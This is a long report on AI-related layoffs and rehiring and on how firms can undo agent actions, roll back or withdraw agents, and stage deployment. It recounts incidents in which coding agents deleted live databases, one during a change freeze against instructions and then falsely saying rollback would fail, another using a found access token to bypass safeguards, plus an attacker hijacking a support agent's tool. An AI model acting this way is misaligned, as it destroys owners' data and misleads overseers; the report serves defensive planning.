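IBM's internal assistant, AskHR, answers 94% of employees' HR questions without involving a person. In February 2026, the company said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, said this included "all these jobs that we're being told AI can do". IBM did not withdraw AskHR or reduce what it does, although Illingworth groups the company with Ford and Commonwealth Bank as a reversal.

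The remaining 6% of questions may account for much more than 6% of the work. IBM describes them as complex cases that need human judgement. If each takes ten times as long as a routine question, they make up 39% of the work. A manager who dismissed 94% of the department because of the 94% figure would leave it badly short of people.

A software engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer that, around 2008, Citibank automated 95% of its telephone support requests over two years and closed a call centre of 7,000 people in Mexico. The new system irritated customers, and the bank feared losing its most valuable ones, so it sent those customers directly to a person and kept the automated menu for everyone else.

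This is one person's recollection of a system without a language model, but it shows that a company can close a large operation and then repair part of the harm without reopening it, if it still has some people to answer the phones. The rest of the harm may fall on less valuable customers, as it did at Citibank, where they were left with the service that had annoyed everyone.

There are probably many more successes than the published cases suggest, because reporters writing about rehiring will not call a company whose customers hardly noticed a change. Other companies have acted too recently to judge. Microsoft, Barclays and the American supermarket chain Kroger all announced AI-related job cuts in 2026, according to Bussewitz, and problems with knowledge or quality may take longer than a few months to appear.

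### Cuts in stages at Meta, and a single cut at Syndio

Meta, the owner of Facebook, planned its staff cuts in two rounds. Huxiu, citing press reports, writes that the most drastic proposals would have shrunk some teams by up to 60%. The first round, in May 2026, affected about 10% of employees. The gap between rounds allowed Meta to cancel the second, which it had planned for November.

Meanwhile, the company had learned more about how AI was changing its work. Changes employees made to internal code with AI had risen by 220% in a year, but new features and improvements for users had risen by only 36%. Serious technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and employees spent 70% more time on emergencies. The share of positive answers in a staff survey fell from 74% to 55%.

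These figures don't prove that AI caused the incidents, since a company that has just dismissed many people and reorganized the rest may have more accidents anyway. But Meta hardly needed to separate the two causes to decide whether to start a second round, because either one was a reason to wait. If Meta had judged its progress only by the amount of code, it would have seen a threefold increase and might have gone ahead.

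Syndio, a company that sells software for pay decisions, laid off a group of employees in May 2026 to become leaner for the AI era. Its chief executive, Maria Colacurcio, expected the others to stay because jobs were scarce. Some of the people Syndio most wanted to retain resigned over the next few months. The company reopened positions in August and rehired Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist it had laid off after five years.

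Syndio planned for the people it dismissed but not for those who would leave afterwards. The customer service firm could make the same mistake. If it dismisses 20 of its 100 employees and another 15 find jobs elsewhere because they expect to be next, it will have lost 35 people, including 15 it did not choose.

### How many employers have rehired

Most customer service departments have not cut staff because of AI. Gartner surveyed 275 service leaders and found that 21% had made such cuts, as Gibson reports. Their departments had cut an average of 16.7% of their human workforce over 18 months. If all the surveyed departments were the same size, that would be about 3.5% of their combined workforce. In an earlier Gartner survey of 321 leaders, in October 2025, 20% had made such cuts, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026).

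A department that cuts 16.7% of its staff is far from deploying agents wholesale. In the customer service firm, 17 of 100 people would leave. Companies' wider use of AI also seems partial. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives that Ivanova cites, only 16% of AI projects had spread across the whole company, and a quarter had delivered the expected return.

Several surveys have covered what happened after the cuts. In February 2026, Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources professionals who had been involved in layoffs in the previous year. Robert Half surveyed more than 2,000 hiring managers in the United States. Orgvue, a software company, surveyed business leaders in 2025, 39% of whom had made people redundant because of AI. The percentages reporters quote from these surveys describe different groups.

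| Survey | Result | Share | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Rehired people after earlier cuts | 7% | All service leaders surveyed |
| Robert Half | Restored the same or similar roles | 32% | Companies that had cut roles because of AI |
| Careerminds | Refilled more than half of the posts | 35.6% | Companies with AI-related layoffs |
| Careerminds | Said the layoffs were not worth it | 54.6% | Companies with AI-related layoffs |
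| Orgvue | Admitted wrong decisions about redundancies | 55% | Leaders who had made AI-related redundancies |

Gartner's 7% can't be compared directly with Robert Half's 32%, because it is a share of all the leaders surveyed, and only 21% of them had made AI-related cuts. If all the rehiring followed such cuts, a third of the leaders who made them rehired, which is almost exactly Robert Half's figure. The actual share could be lower, because some leaders may have rehired after cuts unrelated to AI.

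Sources differ on which group Robert Half's result describes. Illingworth gives it as 32% of all US hiring managers, while Huxiu applies it only to companies that had cut roles because of AI. TechSpot reports that 29% of the companies surveyed rehired into exactly the same roles.

Careerminds found much more reversal than the other two. About two thirds of its sample had refilled at least a quarter of the posts, with 35.6% refilling over half and another 32.7% refilling between a quarter and a half. More than half had begun to rehire within six months. Part of the difference is probably that everyone in Careerminds' sample had been through a recent layoff, whereas many of Gartner's leaders had reduced staff slowly or not at all.

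The 54.6% is also hard to interpret. According to Huxiu, these companies said that the layoffs were not worth it because AI needed more human supervision than expected, which combines a judgement about the layoffs with a reason for it. A company that regretted its layoffs because customers had complained, or one that was satisfied despite the extra supervision, might not have known how to answer. At the other end, 8.4% said that the restructuring had fully met expectations and that they would do it the same way again, a standard many successful projects would not meet.

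Two of these firms have a commercial interest in the results. Careerminds sells services that help dismissed employees find new work, and Robert Half is paid to place people in jobs, so it benefits when employers conclude that they need to hire. Gartner sells advice to the managers it surveys. These interests don't make the numbers false, but Gartner's finding that most departments have not cut anyone is more surprising and harder to explain as marketing.

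People sometimes cite forecasts alongside these results as if they were measurements. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027, and Forrester predicted in late 2025 that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. In Gartner's latest survey, another 11% of leaders planned to rehire within 18 months. If these were all different departments that had made AI-related cuts, the total would be well over half of the 21%, but the groups may overlap.

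### Why the true rate is uncertain

Companies have reasons to hide a reversal. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which sells employment tests, told Bussewitz that shareholders may have liked the original cuts, which makes it embarrassing to undo them. News reports will therefore miss many reversals. An anonymous survey should miss fewer, though respondents may not know that another department has rehired people under a new job title.

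Layoffs that had little to do with AI cause an error in the opposite direction. Forrester says many companies have blamed future uses of AI for cuts they made for financial reasons, with no tested system ready to take over the work, and calls this "AI washing". Suppose a firm dismisses 20 people because sales are falling and tells investors that AI has made them unnecessary. If it hires 20 people when sales recover, this would look in a survey like a failed attempt to replace staff with AI, although the firm never made one.

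TechSpot mentions data on 2.4 million workers at 142 companies that showed a steady rise in the rehiring of former employees. Hiring records avoid some of the problems of opinion surveys, but they don't show why companies took people back, and some of those employees had presumably left by choice.

Refilling a post does not always fully reverse a layoff. Forrester expects companies to refill some of the posts abroad or at lower wages. Huxiu describes one worker who wrote of being rehired at 40% less pay six weeks after an AI-related layoff. A company that does this has admitted that it needs a person, but the layoff has partly succeeded because the company keeps much of the saving. The decision has not been undone for the employee, who returns to the same work for less money.

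### What it took to go back

The companies have published almost nothing about what their reversals cost, but the cases suggest that the difficulty of reversing depended mainly on whether the workers had already left. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision because its employees were still there. Klarna still had a few thousand outsourced workers when it decided it wanted better human service, so it could begin by trying two new workers. Meta only had to abandon a plan. Ford had to search for experienced engineers, and Syndio had to recruit again after losing people it had meant to keep.

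Rehiring people who have left may also be expensive. According to Beaumont, many don't want to return to a company that laid them off. Those who would consider it ask for more money and want to know how AI will affect their chances of promotion. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, advises them to ask for a renewable one-year contract, with a payment if the company ends it early. An employer that agrees has less freedom to try automation again the following year.

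Robert Half's respondents gave similar reasons for restoring roles. About 40% said that AI could not replace what employees knew about the company, and 38% had underestimated how much human checking it would need. A new hire can start checking AI's work fairly quickly but needs time to learn what former employees knew, as the Canadian government found with its pay advisers.

Many companies avoid dismissals by not replacing people who leave. In Gartner's survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and only 20% used forced reductions. At the 20% annual departure rate that Klarna reports, the customer service firm would have 80 of its 100 employees left after one year and 64 after two. It could stop the decline at any point by hiring again, so this is a form of phased deployment that is fairly cheap to reverse. However, the firm doesn't choose who leaves. All three people who understand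 billing disputes might leave within a few months, while everyone who answers parcel questions stays.

None of this is direct evidence about closing a whole department in one step. In most of these cases, a large majority of the staff stayed, whereas Canada eliminated more than half of its pay adviser positions. The published survey results don't separate companies that handed over work all at once from those that did it in stages, so they can't show which group had to rehire more often. Such a survey would be far more useful if companies also reported what share of the work moved on the first day and how long they kept the people who used to do it.

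## Undoing an agent's actions and withdrawing an agent

Bringing back staff does not repair what an agent has already done. Suppose the customer service firm gives its agents new refund instructions on Monday and discovers on Thursday that they have been refunding orders that arrived safely. The firm now has to deal with the refunds that have gone out, return the agents to last week's version, and take them out of service if it can't restore that version quickly. These are separate jobs, since restoring the old version won't recover any money, and the agents can keep making the same mistakes until they are restored or withdrawn, even if the firm gets the money back.

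### Erasing an action or offsetting it

A firm can delete an agent's draft reply before anyone reads it. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the firm can't erase the payment but can offset it with a refund. If the agent emails one customer's medical details to another, the firm can't erase or offset the disclosure, because the recipient may remember the details even after deleting the message. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in a similar way before an agent takes them, and requires explicit authorization for any action that nobody can compensate for.

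Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the tools the firm gives the agent. If the firm holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, it can delete them before they are sent. The delay also means customers wait longer for answers, so it suits a letter closing an account better than a reply about a parcel.

Offsetting an agent's action preserves later changes that restoring the old data would erase. Suppose an agent wrongly lowers the recorded stock of a lamp from 40 to 30, and a shop then sells 5, leaving 25. Resetting the figure to 40 would erase the sale. The right compensating action adds 10, for a total of 35. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, warns that restoring old data can overwrite other people's changes. It adds that business rules may prevent a full reversal, as when an airline keeps part of the fare for a cancelled flight.

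### Sagas

A database usually treats a task as one transaction, so either all of it takes effect or none of it does. A long task can hold on to the database's resources and delay shorter tasks. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of smaller transactions, with other work running in between. The database then guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions make up for the completed steps.

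*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this method to agents. Each step T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ has a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁.

Suppose an agent at a furniture shop orders 50 chairs from a supplier, pays $4,000 for them, and emails the customer a delivery date.

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
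|---|---|---|
| Order the chairs | Cancel the order | A cancellation fee |
| Pay the supplier | Request a refund | Days without the money |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | A customer who made plans around the first date |

If the email fails, the agent follows the rule by requesting the refund and then canceling the order. Working backwards makes sense here because the payment refers to the order, and a refund is easier to get while the order is still open. Microsoft says that steps don't always have to be undone in exact reverse.

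In this case, though, undoing the purchase would probably be a mistake, since the customer still wants the chairs. The agent should send the email again or have an employee phone the customer. Microsoft recommends trying to finish the task first and compensating only when that is impossible.

Some sagas also have a point of no return, which Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the pivot. If the supplier never gives refunds, the payment is the pivot. The agent can cancel before paying, but afterwards it has to be able to retry every remaining step until it works. Checks that might stop the purchase, such as the customer's credit check, therefore belong before the payment. The email belongs at the end, so that the shop doesn't promise a date for chairs it hasn't bought.

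Splitting a task into steps lets others see it half finished. Another agent might see 50 chairs on order and sell ten of them just before the first agent cancels the order, leaving the shop with ten sold chairs it can't deliver. A compensating action can also fail, for example because the supplier's website is down. The software therefore has to record how far it has got and alert a person if repeated attempts fail.

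### Tests of recovery

An email or payment can go through without the agent receiving confirmation. If the agent assumes the step failed and tries again, it sends a customer a harmless second email or pays a supplier twice, for example $8,000 instead of $4,000.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks with simulated services, including payments, messaging and databases. It ran each task once normally and once with a fault, to distinguish agents that couldn't recover from those that couldn't do the task at all. In the main test, the service made the change but the agent never received confirmation. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but when the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they had completed normally. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

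Larger commercial models did no better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 completed about 79% of normal runs, but when they only retried, they recovered in just 21% of the cases they could otherwise complete.

One remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request so that the service can recognize a repeat and act only once. Attaching keys raised the two commercial models' recovery rate only to 33%, because just three of the 12 tasks used services that could recognize them. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognize the keys, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. Recovery therefore depended mostly on the services the agents were using, so before a firm deploys an agent, it can ask its bank or payment provider whether they recognize idempotency keys.

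The chance of recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. The table shows results for the two commercial models on the four tasks that Sah and colleagues could interrupt at any stage.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

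Checking first helped a lot after a completed change but much less when the change was half done, rescuing only one of the four tasks. In one of the failures, the interrupted operation had left a file that blocked further attempts, and the recovery method had no step for removing it. An agent needs to be able to detect a half-finished change, and it also needs permission and instructions to repair it.

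These percentages come from only 12 tasks and could be quite different for another set of services. Sah and colleagues also left sagas out of the comparison, so their results are better evidence of how often agents need an undo system than of how well one would work.

### Tests of undo systems

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) directly tested compensation with a system that logs every tool the agent uses and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". If a step fails, the system retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally works back through the log to reverse the earlier steps. Ordinary software controls this process, but in the tests a language model identified the pairs by default.

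In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the researchers made the third booking fail. The agent was then supposed to cancel the first two. RAC left no stray bookings in two of three runs. Perera and colleagues' version of SagaLLM did so in one, and ordinary agents never did, even with instructions on how to recover. When the researchers repeated the test with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs.

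Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues were testing their own. Still, the results suggest that undoing even two bookings was unreliable with these models. RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no compensating action for that tool. At the furniture shop, it would therefore ignore an email that had already gone to a customer, which a person would need to know about.

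An undo system can also do damage. In another of the tests, machines broke down permanently, so the agent could not complete its schedule. With no limit on its attempts, SagaLLM kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. Perera and colleagues had modified its code to make it run, so the original might behave differently. Even so, a firm should limit how many compensating actions a system can take before it has to ask a person, because at a real company each one might cancel an order.

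STRATUS, described in *POLAR* (2026), has a separate undo agent that keeps a list of the actions taken. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context together with the files and programs it was using. If only the files were restored, the agent would still treat the deleted work as done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back the agent's context but can only partly roll back the outside world. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and mechanisms for undoing effects such as payments were rarer still.

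### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a freeze on changes to the live system and despite instructions not to proceed without approval.

When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback would not work. Fortune writes that he recovered the data manually, while in a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". The Stack quotes documentation that lists database changes among the things a rollback restores. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, he might have given up on his data. Staff should therefore test beforehand, on a copy, what they can undo, rather than rely on the agent to tell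 them after an accident.

*Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) attributes the incident partly to weak separation between test and live systems and to excessive permissions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is probably the most useful change because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

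PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar accident in April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in a single command, causing a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway, the cloud provider, later recovered the data, apparently in full.

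Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo anything they deleted through its website. But the agent had found an access token in a file and used it to send the delete command directly to Railway's servers. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that deletions sent this way took effect immediately and could not be undone. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes. Companies often build safeguards into the screens that people use, so a firm should check that the same safeguards cover every route an agent can use.

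Both companies were lucky that a usable copy existed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a TV show that could not air after an agent reportedly erased the finished season.

### Returning to an earlier version of an agent

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, memory, tools, the software that coordinates its steps, and the constraints on what it may do, according to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026). Changing any of these creates a new version, so returning to an earlier version can involve restoring all of them.

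Suppose the customer service firm restores last week's refund instructions but leaves everything else alone. While the faulty version was running, the agents saved notes about past cases, including a note that refunds under $200 need no proof. The restored agents will read that note and may repeat the mistake. Deleting every note since Monday would also delete the agents' record of what they promised customers. The firm has to keep the facts about each case while discarding the bad lessons, which is much easier if it stores facts and lessons separately.

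Restoring an agent's old instructions can also cause errors if its tools have changed. If the new refund tool expects amounts in cents and the old instructions give them in dollars, an agent trying to refund $20 will enter 20 and send the customer 20 cents. The firm also has to restore the old routing rules, which determine which requests go to which agent. Otherwise the old version may receive billing disputes that only the new one could handle. If the firm rents its model, it has to know whether the supplier still offers the earlier one.

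Lonkar recommends testing the rollback procedure and preparing a package with the earlier configuration, the matching tool versions, the routing, and the steps for converting memory back to its old format. The firm could practice a rollback at a quiet time, before it needs one urgently.

After returning to the earlier version, the firm still has to find and correct the refunds from Monday to Thursday. Recording the version number with every action would let the firm list them in minutes instead of rereading four days of conversations.

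### Deciding whether to keep an update

Firms will need fewer rollbacks if they reject harmful updates before applying them. Some agents propose changes to their own instructions or memory, and a firm may use another model to score the results. Lonkar's paper shows how an evaluator that scores too generously can let harmful changes through, no matter how many tasks it scores.

Under Lonkar's method, the firm first freezes the proposed version so that nobody can adjust it during the test, then compares it with the current version on fresh tasks. The proposed version must be meaningfully better on at least one main goal, without being much worse at anything on a list of protected abilities.

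The firm compares each new version's protected abilities with those of a fixed older version. If each of ten updates makes the agent 1 percentage point less accurate, every update might look acceptable next to the version before it, even though accuracy falls by 10 points in total. A version that passes must also meet fixed rules, such as limits on data access, and then do well on a small share of live work before the firm adopts it.

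To allow for a generous evaluator, the firm takes a separate sample of tasks and scores them twice, once with the usual evaluator and once with a more trustworthy procedure, such as a panel of people. The difference shows how much the usual evaluator exaggerates the improvement. The firm adopts the update only if this lower estimate is high enough:

measured improvement − allowance for chance − upper estimate of the exaggeration

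Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns, each with ten proposed updates. Every update was equally likely to be good or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, good updates raised the true score by 0.25 and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. An update needed an improvement of at least 0.05 to pass.

When the evaluator exaggerated by 0.25, a harmful update with a true effect of −0.10 appeared to be an improvement of 0.15, well above the bar. A rule without the correction for exaggeration accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About three in 3,000 campaigns would contain only good updates by chance, so the rule failed in nearly every campaign where it could have. The method with the correction accepted no harmful updates.

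Larger samples did not help the naive rule. It made the same number of errors with 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tasks per update. More data reduces only the allowance for chance, which is

√(2 ln(1/e) / n)

where n is the number of tasks and e is the accepted probability of error. This allowance is roughly 0.05 with 5,000 tasks and 0.01 with 80,000. The naive rule's lower estimate for a harmful update therefore rises from about 0.10 to about 0.14, when the true figure is −0.10. More data made the harmful update look like a safer choice. In the same way, weighing a parcel a thousand times on a scale that reads 2 kg too heavy gives a very precise wrong answer.

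When the evaluator in this simulation exaggerated by 0.10, harmful updates appeared to change nothing, and the naive rule rejected them all. The exaggeration had to exceed 0.15, the distance between the harmful effect and the bar, before the rule was at risk of accepting them. A firm can therefore get some protection by raising the bar, though it will also reject more small improvements.

The corrected method needed large samples for a different reason, to avoid rejecting good updates. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, it accepted only 53% to 76% of them, depending on the exaggeration, and with 20,000 it accepted them all. Lonkar also calculates that detecting a smaller margin of 0.10 could take about 67,700 double-scored comparisons for a single measure of the first update. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each, this would take more than 5,600 hours. The formulas assume the worst case,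 so a firm could manage with fewer comparisons, but few firms could review anything close to this many for every change of instructions.

The correction also fails if the double-scored tasks differ from the rest. In another simulation, the evaluator exaggerated by 0.25 on the main tasks but by only 0.05 on the sample used to check it. Harmful updates still appeared to be worth 0.10 after the correction, and the method accepted at least one in each of the 3,000 campaigns. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge had a similar problem with newer models. The customer service firm would make this mistake if it checked its evaluator on parcel questions and then relied on it for billing disputes.

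Lonkar didn't test any real agents, so the simulation shows how the arithmetic works but not how often evaluators exaggerate enough to matter. Rare disasters also barely change an average score. An agent that deletes a database once in 10,000 tasks could pass easily, so the method has fixed rules as well as scores.

### Taking an agent out of service

Switching off an agent stops it from making new mistakes, but someone still has to do its work. In the earlier example of a phased deployment, the firm had moved seven of its ten types of request to agents and had 30 employees left, all busy with the other three. If each employee handles 20 requests a day, switching off the agents leaves 1,400 requests a day unanswered, and 7,000 customers are waiting after a five-day working week.

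Managers may therefore be right to keep faulty agents running. If the agents mishandle a tenth of their requests, 140 customers a day get bad service, but if they were switched off, all 1,400 would get none. No answer is better than a wrong one when the mistakes are severe, such as sending people's medical details to strangers. But for a firm without substitutes, the agents have to do a good deal of harm before switching them off is the better choice. The Canadian government was in this position after cutting its pay advisers.

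A firm can sometimes withdraw only part of its agents' authority. If the fault affects only refunds, the agents could continue to answer parcel questions and prepare refunds for a person to approve. Suppose it takes ten people to handle 200 refund requests a day from start to finish, and approving a prepared refund takes a fifth as long as handling the whole request. The approvals would then take two people.

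To withdraw an agent completely, the firm has to close the program and cancel the agent's passwords and access tokens, as PocketOS's accident with a forgotten token suggests. It also has to find tasks that the agent left half done, such as an order for chairs that it paid for without telling the customer, and either finish them or compensate for them. Other agents may also depend on the one it has withdrawn. If the complaints agent keeps promising refunds after the firm has switched off the refund agent, the backlog will include promises that nobody knows about.

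The people who take over from an agent need the tools to do its job. Agents can work directly with a company's databases, so the company may have stopped paying for the screens and phone lines its employees used. If replacements can't log in until the following week, they can't help customers in the meantime, even if they are otherwise ready to start.

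## What a staged and reversible deployment would require

Before the first cutover, an organization has to prepare to reverse the deployment, because it can't retrain people or renegotiate a contract in the middle of a failure. These preparations cost money and delay the savings from using agents, so the organization has to decide which are worth making.

### Dividing the work

The customer service firm can move work to agents by type of request, by customer, or by how much the agents may do without asking. Moving one type at a time is easiest to organize, but it may reveal nothing about the other nine types. If the firm assigns a random tenth of its customers to agents, it sees every type of request from the first week. Each customer is also served by only one department, so employees don't have to honour promises that an agent made the day before. But the firm has to run two complete departments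 and update both whenever policy changes.

Customers may reasonably object to being the test group. A wrong answer about a missed payment could damage someone's credit record, while one about a parcel is a nuisance. The firm could leave out customers in financial difficulty at first, but it would then have no evidence about how agents treat them and would need to add these customers in a separate stage later.

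The firm can also limit what the agents are allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating each system twice, once for what it can do and once for what it is allowed to do. The framework comes from the oil company ExxonMobil and has five levels of permission.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out a single task when someone calls it | Do the work, with the agent as a tool |
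| A2 | Recommend | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out several steps, with approval or a way to undo or limit the harm | Supervise |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, sometimes through irreversible actions | Set the goal and handle exceptions |
| A5 | Run an operation within an agreed policy | Set the policy |

A system's ability sets the highest level it could have. Reviewers then choose a lower level if the risk is too great, and if even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. One ExxonMobil system can find and repair gaps in drilling data by itself, but the company keeps it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision, but it is allowed only to advise, because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well can't be undone.

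Managers can raise or lower a system's permission level without reassessing its ability. But Zheng and colleagues report no error rates for either ExxonMobil system, so their examples show that a company can use the levels, not that the levels prevent harm.

Approval also works only if people keep paying attention. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too readily, and says continuous human oversight of every task is impractical at scale. A May update advises organizations to monitor how often people override agents and how quickly they respond, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). These figures can be ambiguous. If an employee rejects one refund in 500, the agents may make few mistakes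 or the employee may have stopped reading. The firm could find out by slipping in a few refunds it knows are wrong.

### Running both arrangements at once

Before agents answer any customers, the firm can compare their unsent drafts with employees' replies. If it does this for 200 of its 2,000 daily requests and each comparison takes five minutes, the work would occupy about two people in a department of 100. The people comparing them shouldn't know which reply came from the agent, and they shouldn't assume that the employee was right whenever the replies differ.

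When an agent drafts replies but an employee answers the customer, the drafts test only the start of a conversation, because the firm can't know how the customer would have responded to the agent. Drafts also don't test actions such as issuing a refund. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends running complete tasks in a copy of the live environment and checking what the agent changed as well as its final answer. It also recommends recording every step, because an agent can reach a good answer through a faulty process. For example, an agent that never checks whether a parcel arrived will still approve some refunds correctly.

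A payroll comparison has to cover individual employees over several pay periods. The organization also has to repeat it after changing the software, which Queensland Health failed to do.

### How many clean cases are enough

If agents have made no serious errors in a trial, managers still need to know how many they might make later. Suppose each case has the same probability *p* of a serious error, independently of the others. The probability of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

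*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 cases without a serious error, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is 1%. There could still be 1,000 serious errors in the next 100,000 cases, which the firm would handle in ten weeks. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the firm would need 3,000 cases without a serious error. A few errors raise the bound considerably.

| Serious errors found | Upper bound after 300 cases | Upper bound after 3,000 cases |
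|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

The same formula helps decide how large the next stage should be. If a stage of *n* cases had no serious errors, the upper bound for a stage ten times as large is about 30 serious errors, whatever the value of *n*. For a stage three times as large, it is about nine. Even if none of the roughly 1,600 employees in TSB's pilot had found a fault, the result would have been consistent with serious trouble for nearly 10,000 of the bank's 5.2 million customers.

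Large samples take time to collect. If agents handle a tenth of the firm's refund requests, or 20 a day, they need 15 working days to reach 300 and about seven months to reach 3,000. The firm then has to wait another five weeks for late complaints. It may never collect enough cases of rare types of request, so it has to limit the possible harm from those by other means, such as requiring approval for large payments.

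The bound is also too optimistic if reviewers miss errors. If they notice only half of the serious ones, 300 apparently clean cases are consistent with an error rate as high as 2%. The trial cases also have to resemble later ones. If the agents misread a rule that applies to one refund in 500, there is a 55% chance that none of the 300 trial refunds will involve it.

Attackers make the problem harder because they choose requests that are likely to cause errors. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cybersecurity agencies in five countries co-wrote, describes a hypothetical customer support agent connected to a scheduling tool. An attacker takes over the tool and uses the agent's access to reach other agents that handle billing and refunds. A random sample of ordinary requests would not reveal this weakness. The firm needs people to test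 the system by attacking it, and it should restrict what each agent can reach.

Managers should decide beforehand when they will check the results. If a failing system has a 10% chance of passing each weekly test, and managers extend it as soon as it passes, it has a 65% chance of being extended within ten weeks. Managers should also decide beforehand what counts as a serious error. Queensland Health's project board changed its definitions while the software was failing. Someone other than the supplier should decide whether to extend the system, and should settle in advance what happens if the agents pass, so that a successful pilot doesn't continue indefinitely.

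Managers can use these numbers to choose a test, but not to decide how much testing is enough. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for this. Companies judge for themselves which unusual cases to include and what failure rate to accept, so "risk-free" in the paper's title is an aspiration.

### People who can take the work back

Suppose the firm has moved all ten types of request to agents and kept 30 of its 100 employees to check the agents' work and handle exceptions. A fault then stops every agent for ten working days. The 30 employees switch to answering requests, but the work of 70 people goes undone each day, leaving a backlog of 700 person-days. If the firm can spare ten people to clear it after the agents return, they will need 70 working days, or more than three months.

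Agents may be able to clear much of the backlog faster, because the firm can run extra copies. But the firm would have to trust agents that had just failed, and people would still have to sort out the cases those agents had mishandled. If the agents can't return, the backlog grows by another 70 person-days a day.

Keeping 50 employees would reduce the ten-day backlog from 700 person-days to 500. Restoring service after three days with only 30 employees would reduce it to 210, so a firm that can recover quickly needs a smaller reserve. The reserve also only has to cover urgent requests. If only a quarter of requests can't wait ten days, 25 employees could handle them.

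A reserve still reduces the savings. Keeping 20 extra employees for six months costs ten annual salaries. The agents save 70 salaries a year before their own costs, so the reserve takes a seventh of the first year's savings. Managers may be tempted to cut the reserve because nothing has gone wrong, so they should decide in advance what evidence would justify letting these employees go.

The 20 people in reserve can stay in practice by each spending one day a week on randomly chosen live requests. Together they would handle about 4% of the total. They can spend the other days checking the agents' answers.

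Employees joining later also need practice. IMDA points out that agents often take over the entry-level tasks that new employees learn from. It recommends identifying each job's core skills and keeping enough work and training for employees to maintain them. Baker McKenzie reports that the May update adds the risk of an organization no longer knowing how to perform a critical process by hand when its agents fail. The firm answering parcel questions could therefore leave some of them to trainees, even though agents answer them more cheaply.

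Recorded knowledge makes training faster, but employees have little reason to write good notes if the notes will help eliminate their jobs. The firm can pay them for the time they spend writing and guarantee their employment for a fixed period.

### Contracts that let the firm leave

A firm that rents a model needs to know how long the tested version will remain available. If testing a replacement takes three weeks and errors take another five weeks to appear, the firm needs at least eight weeks' notice before the supplier changes or withdraws the old version. It also needs the right to export its conversations, instructions and records of what agents promised, in a format another system can read.

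A firm that stays on a fixed version gives up improvements, which can be as large as the one from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2. The fixed version may also contain a security flaw that the supplier has corrected in the newer one. The firm should therefore use the fixed period to test the next version before moving to it, and it may have to shorten the test for an urgent security fix.

Small customers may not be able to negotiate such terms. They can keep a second supplier's model ready, but then they have to test two agents and maintain two sets of instructions. Models from different suppliers can also still make the same mistakes. For the most urgent work, a few trained employees may be a better fallback than a second model.

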